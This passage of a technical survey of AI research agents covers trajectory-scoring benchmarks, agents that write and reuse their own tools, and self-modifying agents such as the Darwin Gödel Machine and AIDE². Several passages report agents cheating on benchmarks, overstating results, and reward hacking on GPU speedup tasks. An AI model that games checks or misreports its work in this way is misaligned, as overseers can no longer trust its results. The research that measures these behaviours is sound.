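Differences in what the judges could see explain much of the apparent conflict between the alphaXiv scores and the shadow evaluations, in which graders gave the agents' papers two points and one point out of four for quality. A judge who reads only the manuscript can check whether it describes its controls, admits its limitations and gives enough detail to repeat the work. The Opus 4.8 agents did well on these points too. They supplied a script to reproduce every result, and Nguyen called the TabPFN paper's honesty "commendable" while giving the paper the lowest possible score. The graders objected mainly to the choice of data and experiments, and seeing what is wrong with those takes knowledge of the problem.

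The agents on alphaXiv could also choose small questions. A slight variation on an existing benchmark is easy to test carefully, and the study found that agents without human direction clustered around such variations and small open models. Kirgis's agents had to work on someone else's hard question, and graders judged the results by the standard of a top conference. The human papers on alphaXiv were recent preprints, which need not meet that standard.

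AI judges may also be more lenient than human ones. The review subagents in the shadow evaluations mostly gave "weak reject" to papers that the human graders rejected outright, and one outside tool recommended accepting early drafts. Leniency would distort the alphaXiv comparison only if the judges favoured agents' papers, for example by rewarding long lists of limitations. Experts could test this by grading a mixed sample of the same papers and inspecting the code.

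Both studies report that the agents had narrow ideas and exaggerated null results. The TabPFN agent's claim that no internal signal could work is a clear example of both weaknesses.

### Scoring the record instead of the paper

An agent leaves a complete record of its work, whereas a human project usually leaves only a paper about the path that worked. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses this record to score how an agent handles evidence, without using a reference answer or the agent's final score. The method is meant to catch cases like one in RE-Bench, where an agent had to predict a large model's performance from smaller training runs but made its prediction without training models at different scales.

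Their software turns the trajectory into a graph. A language model picks out what the agent did and what it claimed, and must quote the log each time. Ordinary code discards any quotation that does not appear in the log word for word. The language model then answers narrow questions, such as whether a check tests a given prediction. It answers each question three times, and the software uses the majority answer. In the finished graph, only the result of an executed action can support or refute a claim, so an agent gains nothing from impressive hypotheses that it never tests.

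Most scores are simple fractions:

score = opportunities taken / opportunities offered

In one run, 33 of the agent's 59 checks changed the standing of something it had claimed. It also launched 62 experiments, and in 30 cases it read the result and reached a judgement that it did not later withdraw. The average of the two fractions, 0.52, is its score for experiments. Other scores cover whether beliefs rest on evidence and whether the agent repairs or explains ideas that the evidence contradicts. For cheating, the score is 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of instances. These are the averages for runs on PostTrainBench:

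| Model | Evidence | Experiments | Revision | No cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.78 | 0.08 | no score | 0.83 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

A model whose log omits its reasoning scores low here because the software can't identify what the experiments were meant to test, so Opus 5's 0.08 almost certainly doesn't mean that it experiments badly. Fable 5's revision score comes from a single run. GPT-5.5's average cheating score of 0.96 over 12 runs corresponds to one instance of cheating in one run. Opus 5 and Kimi K3 each averaged 0.83, which would result from one instance in each of four runs.

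Shi and colleagues scored 119 existing runs on 12 tasks in post-training, chip design and fast model training. When they compared the agents' claims with the logged results, only 16–29% of the claimed improvements were real. An agent that measures each change once would make many false claims by chance, as in the example of the 20 useless changes, but the 16–29% figure alone doesn't show that this was the cause.

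On nine of ten tasks, the best run tried more new ideas in its second half than the worst run did. If each task were a coin toss, nine or more would come out this way about 1% of the time. The result fits the shadow evaluations, where the agents settled on an approach early and stayed with it. But success could also be the cause, since an agent whose work is going well may have more time left for new ideas.

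Scoring the same run again changed a score by a median of 0.04, and using a different judge model changed it by 0.08, so many of the gaps in the evidence column are too small to rank the models. Repeated scores could also agree even if the judge misread the log. The method doesn't assess whether a question was worth asking. All 12 tasks came with a goal, and an agent that carefully answered a pointless question could still score well.

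The records can also be used to compare research habits, such as whether an agent states a hypothesis before running an experiment or changes direction after a failure. The model explained a median of 43% of the variation in these habits between runs, while the task explained only 7%. Results from one model may therefore be a poor guide to how another will work on the same problem. For example, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol mismanaged the same $3,000 in opposite ways.

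## How an agent writes its own tools

After the warm-up experiment, an agent has 15 logs to read. If they come from an unfamiliar training program, the agent first has to find where the loss appears in each one. It can deal with this in four ways.

- *Calling a supplied tool.* The agent opens each log with the harness's file viewer, and the model picks out the loss from the text. Nobody writes any code, but the logs take up space in the context window.
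- *Writing code that runs once.* The agent writes a few lines of Python that extract the loss, runs them and moves on. For the next log, it has to write them again or copy them from the transcript.
- *Making a tool and keeping it.* The agent saves the code as a function, `read_log(path)`, with a description of what goes in and what comes out. A later run can call the function without seeing its code.
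- *Changing the harness.* The agent edits its own harness so that whenever a training job ends, the software reads the log and adds the final loss to the transcript.

A tool that an agent writes for itself adds one more action the model can take, while a change to the harness alters the loop and can affect every later run, regardless of which actions the model takes.

Saving a program does not make it a tool in this sense. *CUAWright* (2026) counted the files that GPT-5.6 Sol created in OSWorld 2, a set of tasks on a desktop computer. The agent saved at least one program in 85% of the tasks and 776 in total, but it ran only about a quarter of them more than once. In one task, it wrote a program that combined all the images on the desktop into a single picture, so it could look for medical records in one step instead of opening each file. The program was useful for that task, but there was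 little reason to keep it. *Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (2026) likewise calls the tools produced by several well-known tool-writing systems "typically ephemeral".

### From a recurring need to a working tool

Before writing a tool, an agent has to notice that it will face the same problem again. It can miss this because it may have last solved the problem in another run, or in a part of the transcript that a summary has replaced. It can also make the opposite mistake and build a tool for a log format it will never see again.

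People can do this step for the agent. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Amazon that diagnoses alarms from warehouse machinery. It follows a written procedure with 44 decision steps, such as checking whether an error rate is above a threshold. The agent used to write new code each time it reached a step. Since the same steps kept coming up, the researchers had a language model write one tool for each.

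The agent then designs the tool's interface, meaning its name, inputs and outputs. If `read_log` returns only the final loss, the agent can't use it to check whether the loss was still falling. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) examined 810 partly successful programs that agents had written using libraries made by other agents, to find out why the programs contained more code than necessary. In 64% of cases, the main cause was a function that nearly fitted but could not be adapted, or that fitted but took too much code to use. A missing function was the main cause in only 14%. The Amazon tools avoid one kind of inflexibility by taking thresholds as inputs, so the same tool works in warehouses with different limits.

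When the model writes the code, it needs to see real data as well as instructions. Written procedures leave out details such as the names of data fields and what to do with missing values. Kujanpää and colleagues tested each tool on at least 100 cases the model had not seen, and counted it as correct only if it got all of them right:

| What the tool-writing model had | Tools correct on every case |
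|---|---|
| The written procedure | 75.7% |
| The procedure and a record of an agent carrying out the step on real data | 84.9% |
| The procedure and up to three rounds of testing and repair | 89.3% |
| All of these | 94.5% |

Testing can only catch mistakes that the test cases cover. Most of the remaining failures came from four steps. Three of them had rare cases, such as missing values, that neither the procedure nor the tests covered. In the fourth, the procedure was unclear about the period over which to average a measurement, and the repairs made the tool fit the test cases but depart from the instructions. With more test cases and a clearer procedure, a different model got 99.9% of the tools right.

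The agent then stores the tool with a description. Over time, the store fills up with near-duplicates, such as five functions that each read one kind of log. *Yunjue Agent Tech Report* (2026) describes a system that groups similar tools after each batch of tasks and merges them, for example turning several programs for reading web pages into one. However, the merged tool may fail on a special case that one of the old ones handled.

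A stored tool is useful only if the agent can find it later. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* examines 13,562 lines of code that agents had rebuilt for themselves. For 41% of these lines, the library already contained the function, but it was hidden or broken.

Finally, tools can stop working when the programs or data they rely on change. If a new version of the training program writes "train_loss" instead of "loss", `read_log` may crash. In the Amazon system, a crash prompts the agent to write new code for the affected step. A tool that reads the wrong column without crashing is more dangerous, because nothing alerts the agent to the error. Kujanpää and colleagues therefore log every call with the tool's version, inputs and outputs, and a second agent reviews the logs for odd patterns. If it flags a tool, the system generates a new version, which goes into use only after it passes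 the held-out cases and a person approves it. Repairs can also break other tools that depend on the old behaviour, and *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) tests for this, among other things.

### Two systems from 2023

*Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced LATM, a system that divides the work between a strong, expensive model and a weak, cheap one. The strong model, GPT-4, sees three solved examples of a task and writes a general Python function for it. It then writes tests using three more examples. If the tests pass, LATM packages the function with them, because they show how to turn a question into a function call. The weak model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, receives this package and only has to write the call.

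These are some of the results, in per cent of questions answered correctly:

| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo alone | GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4's tool | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deducing the order of five objects | 66.4 | 79.7 | 88.8 |
| Tracking objects that people swap | 61.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Sorting words | 59.2 | 98.3 | 90.9 |
| Finding a meeting time | 18.9 | 100.0 | 55.6 |

The benefit came from having code. When GPT-3.5 Turbo received GPT-4's written reasoning instead of a function, it scored only 36.8% on the first task. The tasks also suited the method because a single algorithm solves every question of each type, which is rare in office work.

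A third model, the dispatcher, decides whether an existing tool fits a new request. If none does, it sets the request aside until there are enough similar ones to make a tool. It was right about 95% of the time, but it only had to tell apart six very different tasks.

LATM was weak at correcting its own errors. The software let GPT-4 correct the function calls in its tests but not the function itself at that stage, and error messages led to a successful correction in only 2 of 60 attempts. GPT-3.5 Turbo was a poor toolmaker on the harder tasks. It failed in all five attempts at the first two tasks above, mostly because its functions worked only on the examples it had seen.

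*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent for the video game Minecraft whose tools, unlike those in LATM, can call one another. GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the agent's current situation, such as making a stone shovel, and writes a program to do it. The harness runs the program and returns any errors. A second copy of GPT-4 then judges whether the agent completed the task. If it did, the program goes into a *skill library*. If four rounds of corrections fail, the agent tries another task.

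To make skills easy to find, GPT-3.5 writes a description of each program, and another model turns the description into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a new task comes up, the software compares embeddings and puts the five most relevant skills in GPT-4's prompt. GPT-4 also has instructions to write functions general enough to become parts of larger ones.

Wang and colleagues tested the finished library in a new world with an empty inventory. Voyager completed four unfamiliar crafting tasks after an average of 18 to 21 rounds of prompting, compared with 26 to 36 without the library. They ran each task only three times. Another agent, AutoGPT, completed none of these tasks on its own but completed some of them with Voyager's library, so the skills also helped an agent that had not written them.

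The judge sometimes failed too, such as when it did not recognise spider string in the inventory as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider. But without the judge, the agent found 73% fewer distinct items.

### Borrowed code and trained toolmakers

LATM and Voyager write every tool from scratch, which limits them to fairly simple programs. A research group may have spent years on software that detects tumours in microscope images, and an agent has no chance of recreating it in an hour. Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools*, present ToolMaker, which turns such published code into tools. It receives a short description of the task, the address of the code and an example of the inputs. It then works as follows:

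1. An agent installs the code with all the other software and data it needs, and the harness saves a snapshot of the whole environment.
2. A second agent explores the code, and the model plans and writes a Python function that performs the task.
3. The harness restores the snapshot and runs the function on the example inputs.
4. The model judges whether the output is plausible. If so, the tool is finished.
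5. Otherwise, an agent looks for the cause of the failure, the model rewrites the function and adds a summary of the attempt to its history, and the process returns to step 3.

Restoring the snapshot ensures that the function doesn't depend on anything left over from a failed attempt. In one task, the tool had to train a model on images of tissue. ToolMaker needed nine rounds of corrections, during which it found that it had to extract features from the images before training the model. Tools cost $0.94 each to make, on average.

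ToolMaker isn't given the correct output, so it relies on the model's judgement and a representative example. One tool for predicting protein structure failed whenever part of the input sequence was masked, because the example had no masked part. When Wölflein and colleagues added one to the example and ran ToolMaker again, the new tool passed every test. *ToolRosella* (2026) applied a similar approach to 122 collections of scientific code and converted 61.5% of them into tools.

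None of these systems uses a model trained specifically to make tools. In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to train one small model, with 4 billion parameters, to both make and use tools. In half of each training batch, the model sees four solved puzzles and writes a function, along with a *schema* that lists the function's name and inputs. A recent copy of the model then tries to solve 16 harder puzzles of the same type with this tool. In the other half, the model sees schemas but no code, and has to pick the right tool and call it correctly.

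The reward for a building attempt depends on whether the code and the schema match, how many of the 16 puzzles the copy solved by calling the tool, and a quality score from a separate language model. Puzzles solved without the tool don't count, since otherwise the model could earn the reward by working out the answers in text. If the schema is unclear, the copy can't use the tool and the reward falls.

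On ten types of puzzle not in its training, the model averaged about 80%. Without training, the same model scored 58% with LATM's method and 77% with CRAFT, a more elaborate one. The lead over CRAFT is only about 1.5 times the spread between repeated evaluations. The tools also worked for other models. A larger, 30-billion-parameter model did slightly better on these puzzles with the small model's tools than with its own (74.5% against 71.9%). This reverses the roles in LATM, where the larger model writes tools for the smaller one.

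Tam and colleagues credit the joint training, because two models trained separately, one to build tools and one to use them, scored only 59%. But the builder in that pair had also learned from a different evaluator, which may explain part of the gap. When they trained one model on both jobs but never updated the copy that tested its tools, it scored 67%, slightly less than the 69% of a model trained only to build. The benefit therefore seems to depend on the tester improving along with the builder.

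### When a tool pays for itself

Suppose a tool costs M tokens to make and u tokens each time the agent uses it, while doing the task without the tool costs d tokens. After n uses, the tool has saved tokens if

M + n·u < n·d, or n > M / (d − u)

If `read_log` takes 60,000 tokens to make and 2,000 per use, and reading a log without it takes 8,000, each use saves 6,000 tokens, so the agent recovers the initial 60,000 after 10 uses. Reading the 15 warm-up logs would take 90,000 tokens with the tool, including making it, and 120,000 without. To compare two logs once, the agent should write code for that one comparison or read the logs directly. If using the tool takes as many tokens as reading a log directly, making the tool never saves tokens.

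The formula leaves out tools that turn out to be useless. In one set of tasks in *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 made 21 tools and used 12 of them in later tasks, and using such tools produced no detectable gain in scores. If only half of tools are used again, each useful one has to save enough to cover the making of two, and the break-even point doubles to 20 uses. Repairs also add to M. If the log format changed after every eight runs and the agent had to rebuild `read_log` each time, making the tool would be a waste.

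With two models, the calculation has to use prices instead of tokens. When Cai and colleagues wrote their paper, a GPT-4 call cost about 15 times as much as a GPT-3.5 Turbo call. If making a tool took 20 GPT-4 calls, and GPT-3.5 Turbo could then answer each request in one call, the total cost would be lower than using one GPT-4 call per request from the 22nd request onward.

Generating the Amazon system's 44 tools took about 800,000 tokens, and the agent's output fell from 14,998 tokens per alarm to 6,225. At that rate, the saving makes up for the tokens spent on generation after about 91 alarms, and the tools have already handled more than 5,000. This is a rough estimate, because different models made and used the tools, and it leaves out the work of preparing about 8,000 labelled training cases. Saving tokens was only one of the aims. The tools also made the agent faster, and a tool gives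 the same answer every time it receives the same data.

### Agents that edit their own code

A better tool can also become part of the harness, and an agent that writes code can in principle rewrite all of it. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical version of this, the *Gödel machine*, which changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replace the proof with a test. Their system keeps an archive of coding agents, which at first contains a single agent with a command line and a simple file editor. It repeats these steps:

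1. The system picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high benchmark scores are more likely to be picked, and those that already have many offspring are less likely.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark and proposes one new feature.
3. It adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks, then on more if it does well.
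5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The archive keeps agents that score poorly, but they are less likely to become parents. Unlike a keep-or-revert loop, the system can therefore build on an agent that scored worse than its parent. The best agent's line of descent included two such agents.

After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20% for the first agent. Both used the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Picking the best of 80 agents inflates the score somewhat, but luck can't explain most of the gain, because the best agent also beat the first with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19% and the best solved 59.5%.

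The changes were quite ordinary. The agents learned to view a file by line number, to replace specific text instead of a whole file, and to make several attempts and choose the best. Researchers had already built similar features into SWE-agent in 2024. The system may have rediscovered them or drawn on the model's training data, but either way it used tests to find out which ones helped.

Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions. In one, the first agent made all the changes, so no agent edited itself, and progress soon slowed. In the other, the system always continued from the latest version, and one bad change held back later ones. Even in the full version, the agents couldn't change the model's weights, the benchmark, or the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

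Later systems loosen some of these limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions two, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

### Improving a research agent

Fixing bugs is only an indirect measure of whether an agent can improve an AI system. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), published in September by the company Weco AI, measures this more directly. Its system, AIDE², rewrites the harness of a simplified version of AIDE, the tree-searching research agent described earlier, but leaves the models unchanged. Each new version has to improve programs for machine learning, optimisation puzzles and agent design, with a fixed dollar budget per task.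 AIDE² averages the version's scores on hidden data and keeps the rewrite only if that average beats the best so far.

In an eight-day run, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for Weco's own agent, which people had developed over two years. The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence of progress. If none of the 99 had any effect, the loop would still accept about four because of noise, by the same calculation as for autoresearch. Two further runs accepted two and four.

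Tests on tasks not used in the selection are much better evidence. The final agent beat the starting one on all four outside benchmarks, including MLE-bench and FML-bench, and matched or beat Weco's own agent on each. An earlier version, from step 47, beat the final one on two of the four, so the later rewrites did not help on every benchmark.

The most important changes were to search and memory. The starting agent always worked on its best solution and sent its full history to the model. The final agent divided its effort among five strategies, such as cautious changes and complete rewrites. It also sent a short summary instead of the full history, which made its prompts up to 50 times shorter. Some of the new code does nothing useful. One rule was meant to avoid choosing a solution with a lucky score, but Srikanth and colleagues found that it never changed a choice.

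Another change repaired a scoring script that failed completely whenever one test case crashed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system fixed the flaw rather than exploiting it. Still, part of the rise in the grade may come from this repair rather than from better research.

They also checked for verifier exploitation, which they call *reward hacking*. The agents had to speed up small programs that run on graphics processors, and some of the resulting programs were fast in isolation but brought no such gain in actual training. This happened in 55% of 38 cases with the starting agent and 32% with the final one. The rate for Weco's own agent was 39%, only about three more cases than with the final agent.

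The word "recursive" in the title could be misleading. In the main run, Weco's own agent, using Claude Opus 4.7, wrote all the rewrites of the agents being improved, but it stayed the same throughout. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, each parent edits its own code.

In a separate test, Srikanth and colleagues put the improved agent from step 47 in charge of the rewriting and compared it with Weco's human-built agent, with three runs of 50 steps each. Their final grades averaged 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. The two agents were therefore about equally good at making further improvements, but three runs are too few to tell whether the improved agent was better.

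## Tests of tool-building

Suppose the agent with 15 warm-up logs writes `read_log`, uses it, and correctly reports which setting had the lowest loss. The correct answer is only weak evidence that the tool worked or helped. `read_log` may have failed on three logs, which the agent then read itself. Even if the tool worked, the agent might have done just as well by running a few lines of Python without saving them as a tool. A wrong answer would be no better as evidence that the tool was faulty, because the agent could have called a working tool on the wrong file.

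Researchers can avoid this problem by testing the tool separately from the agent, as a programmer would test any function, or by taking the tool away to see whether the agent does worse.

### Scoring the tool itself

Wölflein and colleagues tested ToolMaker, their system for turning published scientific code into tools, on 15 tasks with 124 hidden tests. With GPT-4o, its tools passed 116 of the tests (94%), but only 12 of the 15 tools (80%) were correct. The 80% figure matters more to someone who needs a particular tool to work. A summary of the research paper behind the code reduced the number of corrections ToolMaker needed, for example from nine rounds to five for the tool that trains a model on tissue images.

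ToolMaker receives a description of the tool it has to make. Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Genesis*, instead give a model only a general requirement in ordinary language. The model has to decide which tools to offer, design their inputs and write the code. The test uses 86 existing *servers*, programs that each offer a set of related tools to language models, with 508 tools in all. It scores the model's version of each server at four levels:

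- whether the server starts and lists its tools in a valid format
- how closely the tools' interfaces match those of the original server
- whether the tools pass unit tests, which in the strict version include invalid and extreme inputs
- how useful the tools are to another agent, which always runs on the same small model, Qwen3-14B. A score of 1 means they are as useful as the original tools.

Each model either wrote everything in one attempt or worked in a loop of up to ten steps, in which it could run its code and repair it. These are some of the results:

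| Model and method | Servers that run | Interface match | Tools passing strict tests | Later usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, one attempt | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.1, loop | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, one attempt | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, loop | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-4B, loop | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

The loop mattered more than the choice between the two leading models. Adding it brought Gemini 3 Flash from far behind GPT-5.1 to almost level.

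Only about a quarter of the best models' tools passed the strict tests, yet the tools were more than half as useful as the originals. Ordinary tasks seldom contain the inputs that break a tool, so a test that counted only solved tasks would have missed most of the defects. The strict score may be somewhat harsh, because many of the expected outputs come from recorded calls to the original tools, and a sensible tool could fail for returning its results differently. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones probably score higher.

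A growing collection of tools has problems that tests of single tools can't detect, such as duplicates. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *EvolveTool-Bench*, give agents nine sessions of 11 related tasks. In each session, three tasks need only the tools supplied at the start, two need something new, two are variants of earlier tasks, one requires combining tools, and two have awkward inputs. The remaining task is a regression check, which tests whether something that used to work still does. Many tasks use file formats that a model can't know from its training. The score for the whole collection is the average of six fractions:

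library health = [reuse + (1 − duplication) + quality + use + combination + (1 − regressions)] / 6

Reuse is the share of variant tasks and regression checks in which the agent used an existing tool, and duplication is the share of pairs of tools that do the same thing. Quality is the share of tools that score at least 0.5 on a separate quality scale, and use is the share of tools that the agent used at all. The last two are the share of combination tasks it solved and the share of regression checks it failed. Four systems built on Claude Sonnet 4 had these results:

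| System | New tools | Tasks completed | Reuse | Library health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting tools only | 0 | 66.7% | 48.1% | 41.4% |
| EvoSkill, which writes advice instead of code | 0 | 68.2% | 48.1% | 41.4% |
| New tools without testing | 3 | 67.7% | 48.1% | 38.3% |
| ARISE, which tests tools before keeping them | 22 | 63.6% | 70.4% | 51.7% |

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy conclude that task completion hides large differences in tool quality. But the system with the healthiest library completed the fewest tasks, three fewer out of 99 than with the starting tools alone. They attribute this to the overhead of making tools, but it could also be chance, since they ran no significance tests. Kaliyev also wrote ARISE, so independent results would be welcome. The paper's claim that untested tools are worse than none is based on only three tools, and nine regression checks per system are too few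 to conclude much about regressions.

The tools ARISE kept had passed tests that it generated itself, but they averaged only about 0.34 out of 1 for quality and were weakest on correctness. The hidden tests caught defects that ARISE's own tests had missed. An agent that misunderstands a file format will probably repeat the mistake in its tests.

### Taking the tool away

A correct tool can still be unnecessary. Suppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Tool-Creating LLM Agents Gain Little from Keeping Their Tools*, tested this with a *create-and-discard ablation*. The agent makes a tool as usual, but the software discards it so that nothing carries over to later tasks. If a collection of tools is valuable, an agent that keeps its tools should do better than one that loses them.

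The ten comparisons covered four models, 148 hard programming tasks and 50 airline customer-service tasks. Keeping the tools changed the success rate by a median of +0.4 percentage points and a mean of −0.4, with a range from −9.5 to +6.0. None of the comparisons tested for statistical significance showed a significant effect.

On the airline tasks, agents that made and discarded tools scored 18 points higher than the same models working directly. The harness accounted for 10 of these points, a simple instruction to use the available tools for another 6, and making new tools for only 2, or one task in 50. Researchers who compared only the tool-making agents with the models working directly would have credited all 18 points to tool-making.

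Fifty tasks are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from keeping tools. If two arrangements had different outcomes on a fifth of the tasks, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.2/50), or about 6 percentage points. The tasks may also have had too little in common for a tool to be useful on more than one.

*Is Bash All You Need?* used more tasks, with repetition more likely among them. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did 174 tasks in a simulated software company and 480 in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. In one arrangement, the agents had only a command line. In another, they also had a folder that persisted between tasks and instructions encouraging them to save reusable tools there.

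The agents made 75 tools and used 42 of them in later tasks. They used some of them often, including a script for extracting text from documents, which they used in 254 runs. But with the folder, the average score was 1.6 points lower on the software company tasks (95% confidence interval −3.6 to +0.3) and 0.2 points lower on the professional tasks (−2.4 to +2.0). These intervals make a large benefit unlikely. But each model built only one collection of tools for each set of tasks, so the intervals don't show how much the result depends on the particular tools.

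The saved tools didn't make the agents more efficient either. In the professional tasks where agents used a saved tool, they used on average 63,000 more tokens than with the command line alone. GPT-5.5 also took 6.6 minutes per task instead of 2.4. Its calls to saved tools failed about 20% of the time, compared with 14% for newly written commands, mainly because it gave the tools inputs they rejected.

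The likely explanation is that these models can write a short program again whenever they need it. Adding ready-made tools to the command line didn't raise the scores either, although the researchers had chosen the tools to suit the tasks. Without the command line, the agents did much worse, scoring 25 points lower in the software company.

### Tools from a stronger model

Saved tools can help when a stronger model makes them. Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool Illusion*, studied agents that operate websites by clicking and typing. They compared three systems that add tools to such an agent. In two of them, a language model had made the tools by packaging sequences of actions, such as those for running a search. The third, Hybrid-Agent, used interfaces that people had written. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, on a set of simulated websites called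 WebArena:

| Model using the tools | Tools by GPT-5-mini (WALT) | Tools by GPT-4o (SkillWeaver) | Human-made interfaces (Hybrid-Agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −2.0 | −1.8 | +13.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.2 | +1.3 | +19.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.1 | −2.4 | +16.5 |
| Mistral Large 3.1 | +4.9 | −0.7 | +14.6 |
| GPT-5-nano | +4.2 | +2.1 | +12.4 |

GPT-5-mini's tools helped the three models that did worse than GPT-5-mini when working without tools. GPT-4o was weaker than GPT-5-mini, and its tools consistently helped only GPT-5-nano, the one model clearly below GPT-4o's level. This was true on WebArena and on a second set of tasks.

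Lou and colleagues then varied which model made the tools, using one website for each system. GPT-5-nano's success rate rose from 9.9% to 17.6% on one site and from 17.5% to 29.8% on the other when it used GPT-5's tools. GPT-5 gained only about one point on each site from its own tools. GPT-5-mini gained 4.4 points from its own tools on one site and lost 5.3 on the other. Lou and colleagues describe tool-making as a way of passing ability from a strong model to a weaker one, as LATM did with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

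The human-made interfaces communicate directly with the website's own software, while most of the model-made tools only repeat actions the agent could already perform in the browser. An agent with the same direct access might have written equally useful tools, so the large gains from human-made interfaces do not prove that people write better tools.

Adding tools, even useful ones, generally increased token use in all three systems, especially in Hybrid-Agent, where the agent has an average of 437 tools per website to search through. Only WALT, which has about eight tools per website, reduced the number of steps.

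### Why tools helped at Amazon

The clearest benefit comes from the Amazon system that diagnoses warehouse alarms. Kujanpää and colleagues found that calling stored tools instead of writing new code cut the median time per alarm by 42%. On 1,500 past alarms, the error rate fell from 2.8% to 1.8% with one model and from 1.7% to 0.8% with another. The agents' training included examples with tools, but that doesn't explain the improvement. When the researchers switched off the tools in one of these agents, its accuracy was 96.9%, about the same as the 97.2% of an agent trained without tools.

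The Amazon agent worked in much more favourable conditions than the agents in the office and web tests. It repeats the same steps over thousands of alarms, and the researchers had labelled cases for testing each tool. The agents in *Is Bash All You Need?* had to decide for themselves what was worth saving, and they had no labelled cases to check it against.

Amazon also made the tools with a stronger model than the one running the agent, which had to be small enough to respond quickly. This arrangement worked best in the web tests. The tools also prevented mistakes the agent made only some of the time, such as checking a similar but wrong measurement.

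The results therefore conflict less than they seem to. The tools mainly saved time, and they prevented about 15 errors in 1,500 alarms, an improvement of one percentage point. An improvement that small would not be detectable in a test with 50 tasks, and probably not in one with 480.

### When the product is a whole system

In the third kind of test, an agent builds something much larger than a single function. In *LABFACTORY*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 build small scientific systems that then work without its help. One system had to identify signals in DNA that mark where the RNA copy of a gene ends. To build it, the agent trained four neural networks on 17,104 DNA sequences and added a language model to decide uncertain cases. A separate computer then ran the finished system on 3,000 new sequences. The system scored 0.898 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed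 signals and false alarms, compared with a reference value of 0.88.

The paper describes ten such systems, which beat their reference values on all 12 tests. Wu and colleagues selected the ten because they had done so, so the result doesn't show how often such systems succeed. Some of the reference values were also low. Five of the tests have records of a language model answering the questions without any of the new components, and it beat the reference value every time. On one set of medical questions, the new system scored 87.4% and the plain language model 79.3%. But the records don't show whether both used the same model, so the gap may have nothing to do with what the agent built.

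*Evo-Bench* (2026) tests how well a model can improve a harness for searching, office work and general tasks. The model that does the tasks inside the harness stays the same, so a better score has to come from the changes to the harness. The test uses separate tasks for development and final evaluation, and includes only tasks on which a better harness makes a difference. This selection makes the models easier to compare, but the same harness would probably bring a smaller improvement in ordinary work.

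The broadest test is from Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SINGULARITY-BENCH*. Its six tasks cover the main stages of building an AI agent, from training a language model to running many models on a cluster. The agent starts from minimal code, has no internet access and must finish within 4 to 12 hours. The test compares its work with an established human-made system on the same hardware. These are the two best agents' results, with the human-made system set to 1:

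| Task | Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Train a language model from scratch | 1.11 | 1.06 |
| Continue its training on selected data | 1.82 | 1.02 |
| Train a coding agent by reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Build software that serves a large model | 1.41 | 1.19 |
| Build a harness for coding | 1.07 | 0.71 |
| Manage 28 models on a cluster | 1.11 | 0.85 |
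| Average | 1.25 | 0.97 |

The other nine agents had averages between 0.22 and 0.80. Opus 5.5's average depends heavily on the second task and would be 1.14 without it. The agents could also design everything for one specific job, which gave them an advantage over the human-made systems. The reported computing time of about 350 GPU-hours per agent is enough for only one attempt at each task, so nobody knows how much these scores would vary between attempts.

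The harness task is the closest to tool-building. Opus 5.5 had six hours to write a harness using only Python's standard library. Three language models then used it to write fast programs for graphics processors in three tasks and to fix bugs in two others. The harness scored 0.468, compared with 0.438 for Claude Code with the same three models.

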